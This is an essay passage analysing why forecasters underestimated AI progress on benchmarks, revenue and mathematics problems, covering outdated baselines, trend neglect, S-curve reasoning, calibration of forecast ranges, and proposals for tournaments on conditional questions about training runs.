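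In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within "a year or year and a half". Optimists often relied on this statement, while others dismissed it as corporate talk. AI solved one of the problems after about 20 months, which was much closer to his estimate than to the median forecast of 1,000 researchers. Todd's rule for such claims is that what company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months.

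Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year. People had solved one such problem in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year. The forecasters stayed close to that rate even though AI was a different kind of solver and was improving quickly.

### Why forecasters missed

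Outdated starting points explain some of the errors. The clearest example is the revenue question in the AI 2025 survey. Respondents predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey listed the current figure as $4.7 billion, but this used an August number for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The same growth rate applied to the true total would have given a prediction of about $22 billion. The old number therefore accounts for about 40% of the miss, and faster growth than respondents predicted accounts for the rest.

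Outdated baselines don't always make forecasts too low. Some respondents to the same survey started from 55% on SWE-bench Verified, unaware that o3 had reached about 72%, but the group's forecast was still too high.

Neglect of existing trends better explains LEAP's forecasts. The median expert in spring 2026 expected a model to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. Getting there from 1.5 hours takes about 2.4 doublings. If this horizon doubles every 196 days, METR's long-run rate for the 50% horizon, a model will reach eight hours in August 2027. At the faster recent rate, it would take less than a year. The experts must have either expected a sharp slowdown or not looked at the trend. Superforecasters said 2028, which is closer to the trend.

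Todd admits to a subtler version of this error. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge at the time, but the faster trend continued and the forecasts were too low.

Many forecasters also reasoned from S-curves but reached opposite conclusions. Some LEAP panellists thought FrontierMath scores were already starting to level off, at 19%, while others expected progress to speed up as scores approached 50%. Todd attributes part of the error to treating equal point gains as equal progress, when a rise from 2% to 4% may be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

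FrontierMath scores provide a rough test of this explanation. The best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. A straight line through these two points gives 34% at the end of 2025 and 50% in September 2026. An S-curve on which the odds of solving a problem grow at a constant rate gives 77% and 98% for the same dates. The actual score was 41% at the end of 2025, much closer to the straight line, but 94% in September 2026, much closer to the S-curve. Todd is right that thinking in percentage points led forecasters to expect too little by 2026, but an S-curve forecast made in summer 2025 would have been 36 points too high at the end of that year.

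Overconfidence is a weaker explanation than it seems. In the AI 2025 survey, about 150 people per benchmark gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average was 81%, so the ranges were about the right width on average. For revenue, only 58% of ranges contained the result. Five benchmarks in one year are a small sample, even with many forecasters, and people who volunteer a range may be more careful than those who don't. The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU were certainly too narrow, partly because of Hypermind's software.

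Forecasting contests rely on the scores developers report, which affects both the forecasts and the recorded outcomes. Many forecasters predicted low scores on Cybench because they expected companies to hide high ones. The true best score on RE-Bench may have been higher than the recorded one, since the record leaves out models that nobody tested. A developer may also know the result before a public contest closes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 on MMLU.

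None of these explanations accounts for everything, and some experts doubt that there is a special problem to explain. Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI. The AI 2025 respondents and *AI 2027* predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved, and Steinhardt's forecasters expected too much progress on altered images. The many misses since 2025 aren't independent, because better reinforcement learning could have raised scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks together.

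Still, AI progress may be unusually hard to forecast, because skill at forecasting other subjects evidently doesn't transfer fully to it. Alexander reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, yet they too have underestimated AI progress. The comparison with people is inexact. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

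### Questions that no tournament has scored

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months, with separate records for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. This would soon show who deserves attention on short-term questions, but it may not show whom to believe about the longer term. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

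A tournament also scores forecasts only on the questions it includes, so it can't measure how well people foresee abilities that nobody thought to ask about. Organisers tend to choose well-known benchmarks, and a good record on those is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict abilities that no developer is training for.

A developer comparing plans for a training run needs answers to conditional questions about what a model will be able to do if trained in a particular way. Such questions are hard to score because the developer usually carries out only one plan. They may also be harder to answer than ordinary questions. Alexander says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions.

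The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again to see what would have happened under each choice. Small training runs allow the same kind of experiment. An organiser could ask people to predict how changing a small model's objective or data will affect its abilities, then train both versions and score every answer.
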